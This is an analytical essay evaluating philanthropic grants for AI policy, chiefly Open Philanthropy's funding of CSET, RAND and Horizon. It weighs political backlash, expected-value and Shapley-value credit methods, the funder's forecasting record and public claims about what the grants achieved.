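AI companies had strong reasons to fight regulation. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on money in politics, estimates in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That is more than the roughly $171 million in grants to CSET, RAND, GovAI and Horizon since 2019. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Anthropic was one of the donors, so the total doesn't measure the industry's opposition to safety rules.

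The center compares this spending to the cryptocurrency industry's use of elections and lobbying to resist its regulators, and to older efforts by oil and drug companies. By September 2026 investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Industries with this much at stake usually fight regulation, no matter who proposes it, so some organised opposition was close to certain once governments began to consider serious rules.

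It is hard to say whether governments would have considered regulation without the grants. If the grants made regulation more likely, they also gave companies a reason to organise against it earlier and spend more. An evaluator should apply the same assumptions about the grants' influence to both the policy successes and the opposition. For example, anyone who credits RAND with the toughest clauses of Biden's 2023 executive order should also hold it responsible for part of the reaction to them. If an evaluator thinks ChatGPT and Biden's alarm would have produced the order without RAND, they should accept that most of the backlash would have happened too.

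The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also contributed to the backlash, and the AI policy grants did not cause it. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known effective altruist until the company failed in November 2022, and he was later convicted of fraud. The movement had grown steadily until that year, then struggled for several years. In 2023, Politico introduced effective altruism to its readers as the movement Bankman-Fried had made famous, and the 2026 memo also mentions him.

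Without the FTX fraud, reporters could still have written about a billionaire who paid congressional fellows, but the story would have been less damaging. Open Philanthropy could hardly have foreseen the fraud when it launched CSET in 2019, so the fraud is a poor reason to call that decision careless. It still belongs in an account of the grants' downsides, because effective altruism and the grantees linked to it lost some of their reputation.

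Setting aside the industry's interests and FTX, the harm that depended most clearly on the grants came from things the funder or grantees controlled. These include the request for secrecy about the licensing proposal, the overlapping seats at Anthropic and the refusal to say how much Horizon had received, none of which was necessary for the research.

### Did the label change any decision?

Polls are little help in judging whether the connection with effective altruism did harm. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, but that question doesn't measure what people think of a policy's sponsors. Forlini also reports that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the administration's campaign began. If officials hoped to calm the public, they had not succeeded by late September. But the hacking incidents and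 company heads' warnings were in the news during the same period, and either could have hidden an effect of the campaign.

The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to inspire the movement, cited a more relevant finding in his reply to the administration, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil 2026). He wrote that, according to The Economist, most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. Those people are an unusual group, though, and someone can approve of giving effectively while distrusting a think tank funded by effective altruists.

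A funder could run an experiment to test whether the effective-altruist label affects support for a proposal. Researchers would describe the same proposal, such as a rule that AI companies must hire outside safety auditors, to two randomly chosen groups. They would tell one group only that a think tank had proposed it, and tell the other that donors linked to effective altruism had funded the think tank. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50 per cent, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of a little over 4 percentage points. Repeating the experiment with congressional staff would be more useful because they write the laws, but far fewer of them would answer.

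No public case shows a legislator or official turning against a measure they had supported after learning who was behind it, which would be the best evidence from real decisions. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, some time after Cruz had publicised RAND's part in it, but Trump's general opposition to regulating AI is enough to explain the revocation. Curi and Caputo report that when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. That decision affected only a company's access, and the officials may have been thinking of Amodei's personality or politics.

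Even while it was denouncing effective altruists, the Trump administration adopted a policy much like one from an Open Philanthropy grantee. The outside auditors that Trump's task force demanded in December resemble the independent assessments that Alstott had recommended at RAND. This suggests that a link to effective altruism doesn't necessarily stop officials from adopting an idea. The link may still hurt an idea's chances, since the auditors were part of an accord with the companies, and the same officials might have rejected the idea if RAND had brought it to them.

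### Allied causes and dependence on one donor

The different causes that effective altruists support can damage each other. Warnings about AI brought hostile attention to the whole movement, and its concern for shrimp then gave opponents of AI regulation something to mock. Berger accepts that seeming weird is a disadvantage. He also thinks philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical argument that might not win a majority vote, and he says this is part of why Coefficient Giving spends so much on global health.

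There is no sign yet that the attacks have reduced funding for the other causes. Robinson says that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. By early September 2026, Coefficient Giving had spent more than twice as much as it had in 2025, and it expected to give away $2 billion over the year. But those figures date from before the campaign, and they reflect the decisions of a few committed donors. Losses would first appear elsewhere, for example if a health ministry or a Republican senator became unwilling to work with a charity because of its backers. Robinson also cited attendance at a New York conference in October as a sign of recovery. A full conference is good news about existing supporters, but an evaluator can't use it to judge whether officials are staying away.

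Dependence on one funder is better documented. Politico described CSET in 2023 as almost entirely funded by Open Philanthropy. If a centre would not exist without one donor, the grant's effect on the centre is easy to prove, but the centre may not survive losing that donor. A donor's collapse can also affect grants already made. After FTX failed, its creditors' representatives recovered money from groups that had received grants from its Future Fund, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that charities still have that experience in mind.

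Open Philanthropy has been looking for donors other than Good Ventures, and in 2024 they provided about 15 per cent of the money it raised or directed. Stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI may create a much larger source of funding. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, annual giving would rise by $37 billion.

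That money would make grantees less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but it would make more of them dependent on how well AI companies do. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) points to Redwood Research, a safety group that received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse the Hugging Face breach, and Berger says that such expertise would clearly not exist without philanthropy. Stan worries that if future grants come from AI shares, funding for independent scrutiny will rise and fall with the value of the companies being scrutinised. Berger insists that Coefficient Giving is not "the Anthropic Foundation", and its present donors have publicly told Anthropic to slow down. Grantees who hope for gifts from Anthropic's employees may find it harder to do the same. One safeguard is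 to limit each funder's share of the budget, as TechCongress does, although the limit would have to count all donors whose wealth comes from the same company as a single funder.

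## Combining benefits and harms in one estimate

CSET may have improved the rule on chip exports, and its donor's grants may also have helped to provoke a backlash. To judge whether the money was well spent, an evaluator has to put benefits and harms on one scale and weight each by how likely it is. The result is an expected value, meaning the average result if the donor could make the same grant many times over:

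Expected value = (chance of the funding link × chance of the policy link × chance of the outcome link × value of the policy change) − expected harms

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps happened. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator thinks it 90 per cent likely that a grantee's work depended on the grant, 20 per cent likely that the work then changed a policy, and 60 per cent likely that the change did $1 billion worth of good. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10.8 per cent, so the expected benefit is $108 million.

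Some harms come from the policy itself. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that the change did $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $36 million. Backlash can arise even if no policy changes, so the evaluator should not multiply its expected harm by the policy link. A 10 per cent chance of a backlash costing $100 million subtracts another $10 million. That leaves $62 million to set against the cost of the grant.

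Evaluators already estimate the funding link in other fields. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that the next programme of preventive malaria medicine would go unfunded without the charity GiveWell recommends. The chance is about 40 per cent for bednets, because more donors pay for them.

*Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) describes the calculation Open Philanthropy used for health and income grants. Staff multiplied the benefit per year by the number of years and the chance of success, then divided by the cost. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) gives the example of a project costing about $350,000 to validate a handheld scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimated a return of about 6,500 times the cost, against a minimum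 of slightly over 2,000. The estimate stayed above the minimum when they moved any one assumption to the pessimistic end of its range.

But several assumptions can be wrong at the same time. The return falls to about 670, a third of the minimum, if four of them are all at the pessimistic end of their ranges: the scanner's chance of acceptance, its adoption by governments, its effect on large and small paint makers, and its share of the credit.

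Slight optimism about each step in a causal chain also compounds when the probabilities are multiplied. Hickman reports that in a review of about 1,000 staff predictions, events rated about 40 per cent likely happened about 35 per cent of the time. With three steps, using 40 per cent for each instead of 35 would raise the combined probability from 4.3 to 6.4 per cent, inflating the whole estimate by about half.

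### Hits-based giving

An honest estimate for most policy grants is that they will probably achieve nothing. Open Philanthropy accepted this in what it called hits-based giving, in which a few very large successes make up for many failures. In 2016 it said it would support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough.

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two hypothetical $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so the funder considers them equally promising.

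The case for taking such risks is partly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, which may have saved a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded early research that led to the contraceptive pill when few others would. One success on that scale could justify many failures. Philanthropists can also back unpopular ideas because they don't answer to voters or shareholders. Safe ideas with obvious appeal probably have funding already.

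These examples may suffer from survivorship bias, because people remember successes and forget failures. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this in a footnote, but replied that its examples came from a fairly short list of prominent donors. Each of those donors could still have made many failed grants.

Counting hits across a whole portfolio, as *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposes, would be a better test than collecting famous cases, but it needs many grants. If each grant has an independent 10 per cent chance of a hit, a donor who makes ten grants has a 35 per cent chance of getting no hits. With 30 grants, that chance falls to 4 per cent. The test also takes a long time, since some of the claimed successes in policy took more than ten years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Track record of policy-oriented philanthropy*.

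Coefficient Giving compares its approach to venture capital, where a few investments earn most of the profit. But an investor in a failed start-up loses only the investment, whereas a policy grant can do far more damage than it cost. Coefficient Giving says it therefore considers the worst plausible case as well as the best. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which is a reason to prefer the safer of two grants that look equally good.

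### When success might do harm

In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its AI governance grants, Luke Muehlhauser showed how much a risk of harm can reduce a grant's value. He imagined a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60 per cent chance of producing nothing. The grant's expected value is 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

He then added a 20 per cent chance of 100 units of harm, which reduced the chance of no effect to 40 per cent. The expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units. Each unit therefore costs $50,000, twice as much as before, even though a large benefit is as likely as it was and twice as likely as a large harm. The table extends his example.

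| Chance of 100 units of benefit | Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 30 units | $33,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 units | No benefit to buy |

The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. A 20 per cent chance of 200 units of harm would also reduce the expected value to zero.

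Muehlhauser concluded that hits-based giving can tolerate more grants that do nothing than grants that do harm. He had been unsure whether grants would do net good or harm more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other work, such as technical AI research. Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might draw so much attention to AI and security that governments would regulate too early.

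Uncertainty about whether the chip controls do good or harm could matter more than everything else in the estimate. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that they do good, and thinks they otherwise do equal harm, should count only 20 per cent of the benefit (60 minus 40). If that confidence is below 50 per cent, the expected value is negative, and evidence that CSET had more influence makes the grant look worse.

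### Dividing the credit

The policy link in the formula measures counterfactual impact, which can count a result several times or not at all, as in the example of the two senators. If a rule worth 60 units needed a donor, a think tank and a willing official, each can claim all 60, for a total of 180. If either of two think tanks could have secured the rule alone, neither can claim any of it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, illustrates this second case with Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus at about the same time.

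The Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, avoids this problem. It is the average amount a contributor adds over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined.

- If all three contributors are necessary, there are six possible orders, and the rule appears only when the last contributor joins. Each contributor comes last in two of the six orders, so each adds 60 twice and nothing four times. The average is 120 ÷ 6 = 20 units.
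- If either of two think tanks is sufficient, there are two possible orders. Whichever joins first adds 60, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first once, so the average is 60 ÷ 2 = 30 units.

| Case | Counterfactual impact of each | Total claimed | Shapley value of each | Total claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three contributors, all necessary | 60 | 180 | 20 | 60 |
| Two contributors, either sufficient | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

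Shapley values always add up to the total, and contributors who play the same part get the same share, though those who play different parts can get very different shares. In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a job worth 100 units and three equally good applicants. The organisation gets 75 units and each applicant about 8. By this measure, whoever creates a job that many people could do gets most of the credit for it, which is a reason to fund new posts rather than better candidates for existing ones.

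The shares also depend on who counts as one contributor. If RAND and the White House were both necessary for a clause in the 2023 executive order, RAND would get half the credit. If the evaluator counted the White House as nine separate offices, all necessary, RAND's share would fall to a tenth for the same work.

In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) accept the Shapley value in principle but argue that using it in aid work would take far more information than anyone has. Using it in policy is no easier. The average issue in Baumgartner and colleagues' lobbying study had 23 major participants, and an exact calculation could require estimating what each of the more than 8 million possible combinations of them would have achieved.

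Sempere thinks donors should use Shapley values to make decisions as well as to divide credit. In one of his examples, two donors can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If each expects the other to support the joint project, each calculates that joining it would add 15 units, while funding a separate project would add 10. Both therefore choose the joint project, and together they produce 15 units instead of 20.

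Donors can avoid that mistake by talking to each other and comparing complete plans. Shapley values can cause a different mistake. For example, a donor might have to choose between helping with a project worth 60 units that someone else will fund anyway and paying for a project worth 20 that nobody else will fund. The Shapley value of joining the first project is 30, so it looks better, even though the donor's money would change nothing there.

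Counterfactual impact is the right measure for a donor's decision, if donors who can coordinate apply it to their joint plan. The Shapley value is better suited to a historical account, where the shares of credit should add up to the total impact.

Funders often use a simpler rule. Hickman says that when Open Philanthropy was one of several funders, it usually claimed a share of the benefit equal to its share of the cost, or made a subjective estimate if it did not know how much the others gave. A claim of credit means little unless the donor says which rule it used. If two donors were both necessary to a project and one paid a tenth of the cost, that donor could claim 10 per cent of the benefit by cost share, 50 per cent by Shapley value and 100 per cent by counterfactual impact.

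### What CSET would have to achieve

Nobody has a reliable dollar value for the chip controls, so it is more useful to calculate how much CSET's influence on them would need to be worth to cover the cost of its grants. Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET total $101.92 million. The assumptions in the table are illustrative.

| Illustrative assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the relevant work depended on the grants | 50% | 70% | 90% |
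| Chance that this work changed the rule | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that the change did good | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that it did equal harm | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Expected cost of backlash | $50 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| **Value the change needs to break even** | **$61 billion** | **$2.5 billion** | **$0.5 billion** |

In the middle case, the chance of harm reduces the 60 per cent chance of good to a net 35 per cent. Multiplying 0.7, 0.2 and 0.35 gives 0.049. The grants and the backlash together cost about $122 million, so to break even, CSET's change to the rule, not the rule as a whole, would have to be worth about $2.5 billion ($122 million ÷ 0.049).

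The calculation leaves out the government's enforcement costs and the sales that American chip companies lost. An estimate should subtract these from the value of the policy rather than add them to the cost of the grants. GiveWell gives the example of a charity that spends $5,000 on pills and causes a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250. GiveWell used to divide the full $10,000 by 1,000 lives, which gives $10 per life. It now divides the charity's $5,000 by the 750 extra lives, which gives about $6.67.

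Breaking even is a low standard for a donor with other good uses for the money. Open Philanthropy described a hypothetical $1 million advocacy grant that saved the American government $100 million as "roughly 100x", which was its traditional minimum. In the middle case, CSET's change to the rule would have to be worth more than $200 billion to reach 100x. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that Open Philanthropy had not yet decided what minimum to use for grants of this kind.

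To see which assumption matters most, the evaluator can change one at a time and leave the rest at their middle values.

| Assumption changed | Break-even value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the work changed the rule, from 5% to 40% | $10 billion to $1.2 billion |
| Balance of good and harm, from the low case to the high case | $8.7 billion to $1.5 billion |
| Chance that the work depended on the grants, from 50% to 90% | $3.5 billion to $1.9 billion |
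| Expected cost of backlash, from $50 million to $5 million | $3.1 billion to $2.2 billion |

The amount spent matters less. Using the $42 million that CSET reported for its last grant would raise the total by only 3 per cent. Leaving out that grant, because Saif Khan's main papers came before it, would lower the break-even value to $1.7 billion. The policy link has the largest effect within these ranges, but only the balance of good and harm can make breaking even impossible, as it does if harm is as likely as good.

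If CSET only made the controls happen sooner, the $2.5 billion has to come from the time gained. For the grants to break even, the controls must be worth $30 billion a year if they came one month earlier, $5 billion a year if they came six months earlier, and about $0.8 billion a year if they came three years earlier. The required value varies by a factor of 36 across these cases, more than it does for any assumption in the table.

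Hickman's default assumption is that a grant brings a benefit forward by five years, or less in fields where others are active. The strict controls on AI chips lasted only about three years, and others were already moving in the same direction, so five years would be far too long here and a few months is more believable.

Funders also revise their estimates of speed-ups. More than a year after making a grant to test a cheap drug against tuberculosis, Coefficient Giving decided that it should have assumed a speed-up of about three years instead of one. It also lowered its estimate of the chance of success from 40 to about 30 per cent. Together these changes would more than double the expected return, but it also concluded that widespread use of the drug would take longer than it had assumed, which offsets part of the gain.

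Even a good estimate of what the $102 million achieved would not show what another $10 million would do. Côté and Steuwer point out that the benefits of political change come in lumps. In their example, moving a heavy rock takes two farmers, so the first adds nothing and the second seems to do everything. Similarly, a grant can be worth far more than the average if it completes a winning coalition, but may be worth nothing if it arrives after the vote.

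### Whether the numbers can justify anything

The main objection to these calculations is that they can justify almost any grant. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. Ignoring backlash, CSET's grants would then break even if they reduced the chance of catastrophe by about one in a million. No evidence could distinguish such a small reduction from no effect, or from an equally small increase. A group that campaigned against the chip controls could justify its own budget the same way.

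Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* replies that explicit goals and trade-offs make the funder's reasoning clearer and more consistent. Coefficient Giving concedes that models can undervalue benefits that are hard to measure, including policy change, and says it never relies on models alone. GiveWell describes a similar trade-off. Putting a number on a consideration forces staff to decide how much it matters, but very uncertain numbers can make the result less reliable and give a false impression of certainty.

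The reply works only if the funder publishes its assumptions. When Open Philanthropy publicly explained its first CSET grant, it called the grant "an excellent bet" but gave no probabilities, so a critic had nothing specific to dispute. With the table above, someone who thinks CSET had only a 2 per cent chance of changing the rule can use that figure instead of 20 per cent and see that the break-even value rises to $25 billion.

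A funder can publish its assumptions and still choose convenient ones. An evaluator can guard against this by writing down the range for each assumption before calculating the result, and by applying the same method to a grant that almost everyone considers a mistake. If that grant also passes, the assumptions are too generous. The evaluator should also require an effect on policy large enough to show up in drafts, dates or testimony, rather than let a grant pass because of a tiny change in the risk of catastrophe.

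## How the funders and other donors judged the bets

When Open Philanthropy launched CSET in January 2019, it published the centre's goals and its own worries about the grant, but gave no probabilities. The goals and worries make a fair test because Open Philanthropy wrote them before anyone knew what would happen. Starting from the 2022 chip controls is less fair because it means choosing the centre's most famous result with hindsight.

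### CSET against the 2019 plan

The table compares the main goals and risks that Open Philanthropy listed with what followed.

| January 2019 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Goal: assess developments in key technologies, especially abroad | Detailed research on China's chip supply, among much else |
| Goal: give policymakers reports and briefings with practical options | More than 120 reports by August 2021 |
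| Goal: prepare staff and students for key policy jobs | Former staff at the National Security Council, the White House science office and in Congress by August 2021 |
| Risk: AI is too poorly understood for useful advice | Usable advice on chips, but much less sign of it on advanced AI |
| Risk: attention to AI and security leads to premature regulation | Chip controls in 2022, and short-lived reporting duties for AI developers from late 2023 |
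| Risk: Jason Matheny, the founding director, leaves | He left in March 2021 |

CSET met all three goals, but they describe work rather than changes in policy.

It largely avoided the first risk by choosing a concrete subject. Saif Khan did not need to know what advanced AI would be like to work out which machines Chinese chipmakers could not replace. But Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly because it worried about accidents and arms races, and the chip papers are poor evidence that CSET could give useful advice on those.

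Whether the second risk came true depends on what counts as premature. The federal government placed no duties on the developers of powerful models until ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, so CSET did not set off an early rush to regulate them. The chip controls are harder to judge, because people who think the controls sped up the race with China would say the government acted too soon and in the wrong way.

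By March 2025 the funder had the opposite complaint. Berger, its chief executive, was disappointed that governments had done so little. AI had advanced so much in six years that each position may have been right when it was held. But a strict law on AI developers might have counted as a harm in 2019 and a success in 2025, so evaluators should say which year's standard they are using.

The third risk, that Matheny would leave, is the easiest to check. Open Philanthropy wrote that if he did, it would need to reconsider its support for CSET and its agreement with the centre's plans. He left for the White House 26 months into a five-year grant, as Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reported. Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET's data science team, took over as interim director and had become director by August.

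That month Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.92 million. Open Philanthropy's public notice is a few sentences long and mentions neither Matheny's departure nor any of the risks from 2019. The staff may well have reconsidered in private and decided that Murdick was a good successor. Outsiders cannot tell, although this was the one condition the funder had publicly attached to its support.

Matheny's move also served the goal of putting well-prepared people in key jobs. The funder could have claimed success either way, by pointing to stable leadership if he had stayed or to an ally in the White House when he left. It could have prevented this by stating in 2019 whether an early move into government would count as a success or a setback.

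CSET called the renewal a vote of confidence in the centre's work and "its policy outcomes", and Murdick told the student newspaper The Hoya that it was "validation funding". Open Philanthropy's notice of the renewal contains no finding about outcomes. The renewal also came 14 months before the chip rule, so it cannot have been a reward for that. Open Philanthropy had already committed $63 million to CSET, which depended on it almost entirely, and a funder in that position has reasons to continue even if the results are middling. Although the funder was probably satisfied, the renewal is weak evidence that any policy had changed.

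### What the forecasting record measures

Open Philanthropy staff who investigate a grant can add predictions to their internal write-up, such as a 70 per cent chance that the grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year, and later mark each one true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 were ready to score. They had marked 382 of these true and 361 false, and had not yet dealt with 487. They had left the other 115 unassessed, often because the wording was too vague.

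Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the result, where a true prediction counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A 70 per cent prediction scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

The 743 scored predictions averaged 0.217, slightly better than guessing. A forecaster who always claims to be 68 per cent sure, and is right 68 per cent of the time, would get about the same score. Untrained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, but they answered different questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of who was more skilful.

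Across most of the range of probabilities, events happened about as often as staff had predicted. The exception was predictions above 90 per cent, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of those. Their main weakness was in telling likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto reports that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grants, suspected that doing better would take real research on each question.

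None of this measures what the grants caused. Suppose a grant investigator had said in January 2021 that there was a 90 per cent chance of tighter controls on chipmaking tools by the end of 2022. The prediction would have earned a nearly perfect score of 0.01, even if nobody in government had ever read a CSET paper. Policies that are likely to happen anyway are easier to predict, so a funder could build an excellent forecasting record by backing groups that advocate them.

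Muehlhauser made the same distinction in an internal document that Prieto quotes. He wrote that the staff might never know whether a grant caused a grantee's success, but could at least check whether their predictions had come true as often as they expected.

Some of the predictions were about the opinions of the funder or of experts it trusted. Prieto's examples include an 80 per cent chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, and a 75 per cent chance that an expert it trusted would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years. These are reasonable things to ask, but a correct answer shows only that the staff could predict these opinions.

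The scoring had weaknesses too. The investigator who wrote a prediction usually also scored it, because they were the funder's main contact with the grantee and heard from the grantee what had happened. Prieto warns that investigators may choose easy questions or give themselves the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without noticing. The scored predictions are also not a random sample, because 36 per cent of those ready to score were overdue, and many of these belonged to active grants that staff would review only when deciding on a renewal.

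The results also don't show how well the staff predicted AI policy. Prieto reports that three-quarters of the programme areas beat a score of 0.25, but he doesn't say which ones. His examples are about vaccines, hens and hiring. About half of the predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13 per cent were for four years or more, while the AI policy grants were supposed to produce results over decades.

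Staff could use forecasts to estimate a grant's effect if they made two for each proposal, one assuming that they fund it and one assuming that they don't. For example, they might give a bill a 60 per cent chance of passing if they pay for a campaign and 45 per cent if they don't. They can check only one of the two forecasts for each proposal, but they reject many proposals and could check the unfunded forecasts against those. If they had expected 45 out of 100 rejected campaigns to reach their goals and 58 did, they would know that they were underestimating how often campaigns succeed without their money. The comparison would be imperfect, since rejected campaigns probably differ from funded ones, but it would be the first evidence from the forecasts that bears on impact.

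An easier step would be to publish any predictions the staff made for CSET's three grants, and their scores. Write-ups typically contained three to eight predictions.

### What the funder has said in public

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published a retrospective on its AI policy grants. The closest thing is Open Philanthropy's late 2020 survey of its AI governance grants, which explains the funder's priorities but does not assess results. It lists 37 grants made since 2015 and estimates that 22 of them went almost entirely to AI governance. Muehlhauser named some work in the field that he thought had improved the odds of a good outcome, whether or not Open Philanthropy had funded it, and added in a footnote that each piece had presumably helped only very slightly. He also said that the staff had no concrete list of intermediate goals because their views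 were changing as they learned, which left nothing definite for a later review to check.

Berger's disappointment in 2025 is the closest the funder has come to a negative verdict. He was describing the state of policy in 2024 and did not say the grants had failed. A grantee can do useful work while policy gets worse, if policy would have got even worse without it. Berger admitted mistakes elsewhere in the AI programme. He thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand its funding for technical safety research, and slow to hire someone to work on protecting AI models from theft. Both admissions are about doing too little, which is easier for a funder to admit than spending money badly.

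A year later, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gave a fuller account of successes. The table shows how it describes the organisation's biggest wins.

| Cause | What Berger claimed | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Grants saved more than 100,000 lives | Results of trials and numbers treated |
| Housing | Grantees led the way on a rezoning of New York City and a California housing law, SB 79 | Whether the measures passed, who pushed for them and how many homes follow |
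| Farm animals | The work improved the lives of more than 3 billion animals | Whether companies kept their promises |
| AI safety | From 2015, grants "jumpstarted" the field | How many people and groups work in it |

Unlike the housing claims, which are about particular laws, Berger's AI claim is about a field. He said the people and organisations he funded had done defining work in governance as well as technical research, but his list of wins includes no AI law or rule that they changed. His main example of an early AI bet that paid off is MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that began with a $250,000 grant in 2019. The programme reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni now work full-time on AI safety and security, a figure with the same flaw as Horizon's and GovAI's. Berger also disclosed that his wife had recently joined MATS's staff.

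A concrete win, such as a named law, is easier to check because someone can ask the officials who wrote it, but it isn't necessarily a larger effect. Many groups wanted more housing in New York, and Berger does not say in his letter whether the city would have rezoned without his grantees.

The funder may have left AI laws off the list because it found no case strong enough to claim. It may also have thought that taking credit would hurt its grantees, which was a reasonable fear after the attacks on RAND and Horizon. Or its staff may disagree about whether policies such as the chip controls did good. The omission is therefore only weak evidence of the AI grants' effect, but it does mean that the funder has not publicly argued that they changed a particular policy.

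Coefficient Giving has meanwhile increased its spending. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported in September 2026 that the funder had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It did not say how much of this was for policy, but it had recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

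It had also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator, and the staff approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. The update justifies this speed by citing the chance that transformative AI will arrive within a few years and an expected wave of new donations that grantees should be ready to use. If that is right, a slow and careful process could do more harm than a few bad grants.

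Neither reason depends on evidence that earlier policy grants had worked. The increase shows how urgent the funder thinks the problem is, not whether it thinks the grants to CSET, RAND or Horizon succeeded. Faster decisions also make later evaluation harder unless the staff still write down what they expect. Coefficient Giving had already stopped publishing summary pages for most grants in 2025, so outsiders now get less explanation of its grants even though it is giving much more money.

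### Scott Alexander's list of achievements

Donors and commentators outside the organisation have made stronger claims, both for and against the grants. *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), lists what he thought the movement had achieved. Three of the 11 items under AI concern government. Alexander wrote that effective altruists had become so influential that Politico accused them of taking over Washington, that they had probably helped with Biden's executive order, and that they had helped Britain create its Frontier AI Taskforce.

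Alexander counted something as an achievement if effective altruists had either paid for it or done the work. This is a generous test of contribution. RAND's role in the executive order meets it, but the case for the British taskforce is weaker. Alexander said he had no inside knowledge about the order.

The Politico article is a hostile reporter's estimate of the movement's power, not evidence that a policy changed. It also belongs among the downsides of the grants.

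He was stricter about crediting effective altruism for progress on animal welfare than for progress on AI policy. His sources suggested that campaigns had moved about 800 million chickens out of cages, and he halved the figure because some of the groups involved had no link to effective altruism. He made no such deduction for the executive order or the taskforce, perhaps because nobody could estimate their total value.

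Alexander wrote openly that his first hundred priorities were to protect the movement and help it grow, and that admitting its mistakes came after those. His list is therefore best read as an advocate's summary, which can be accurate and still leave things out.

Oliver Habryka objected that most of the AI items measured power. Another reader had classed only three of the 11 as gains in influence. Habryka counted eight, including the order, the taskforce and the founding of the field of AI safety, and concluded that the list gave plenty of evidence of the movement's strength but little evidence of whether AI had become safer. The other reader replied that founding a field is different from holding power in it, just as Karl Marx founded communism but holds no office now. Habryka answered that someone who feared the movement might do harm, as communism had, would count many of these items as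 concerns rather than successes.

His objection is right about the policy items. An adviser in the White House or a new taskforce is a means to an end, and showing that either one affected outcomes takes separate evidence. Such gains can also disappear quickly, as another of Alexander's items shows. He credited effective altruists with helping to persuade OpenAI to devote 20 per cent of its resources to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. About a year after the promise, the team's leaders complained that they had never received the computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

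But Habryka's test is very demanding. Nobody can yet observe whether a policy has prevented an AI catastrophe, so almost any achievement in this field will be an intermediate step. It is more useful to distinguish steps that create something lasting, such as the testing institutes in Britain and the United States, from those whose effects last only as long as somebody keeps a job. Habryka also has a stake in the argument, because he runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains the discussion site LessWrong and seeks donations from the same community. He has said that Open Philanthropy's work is bad for the world overall.

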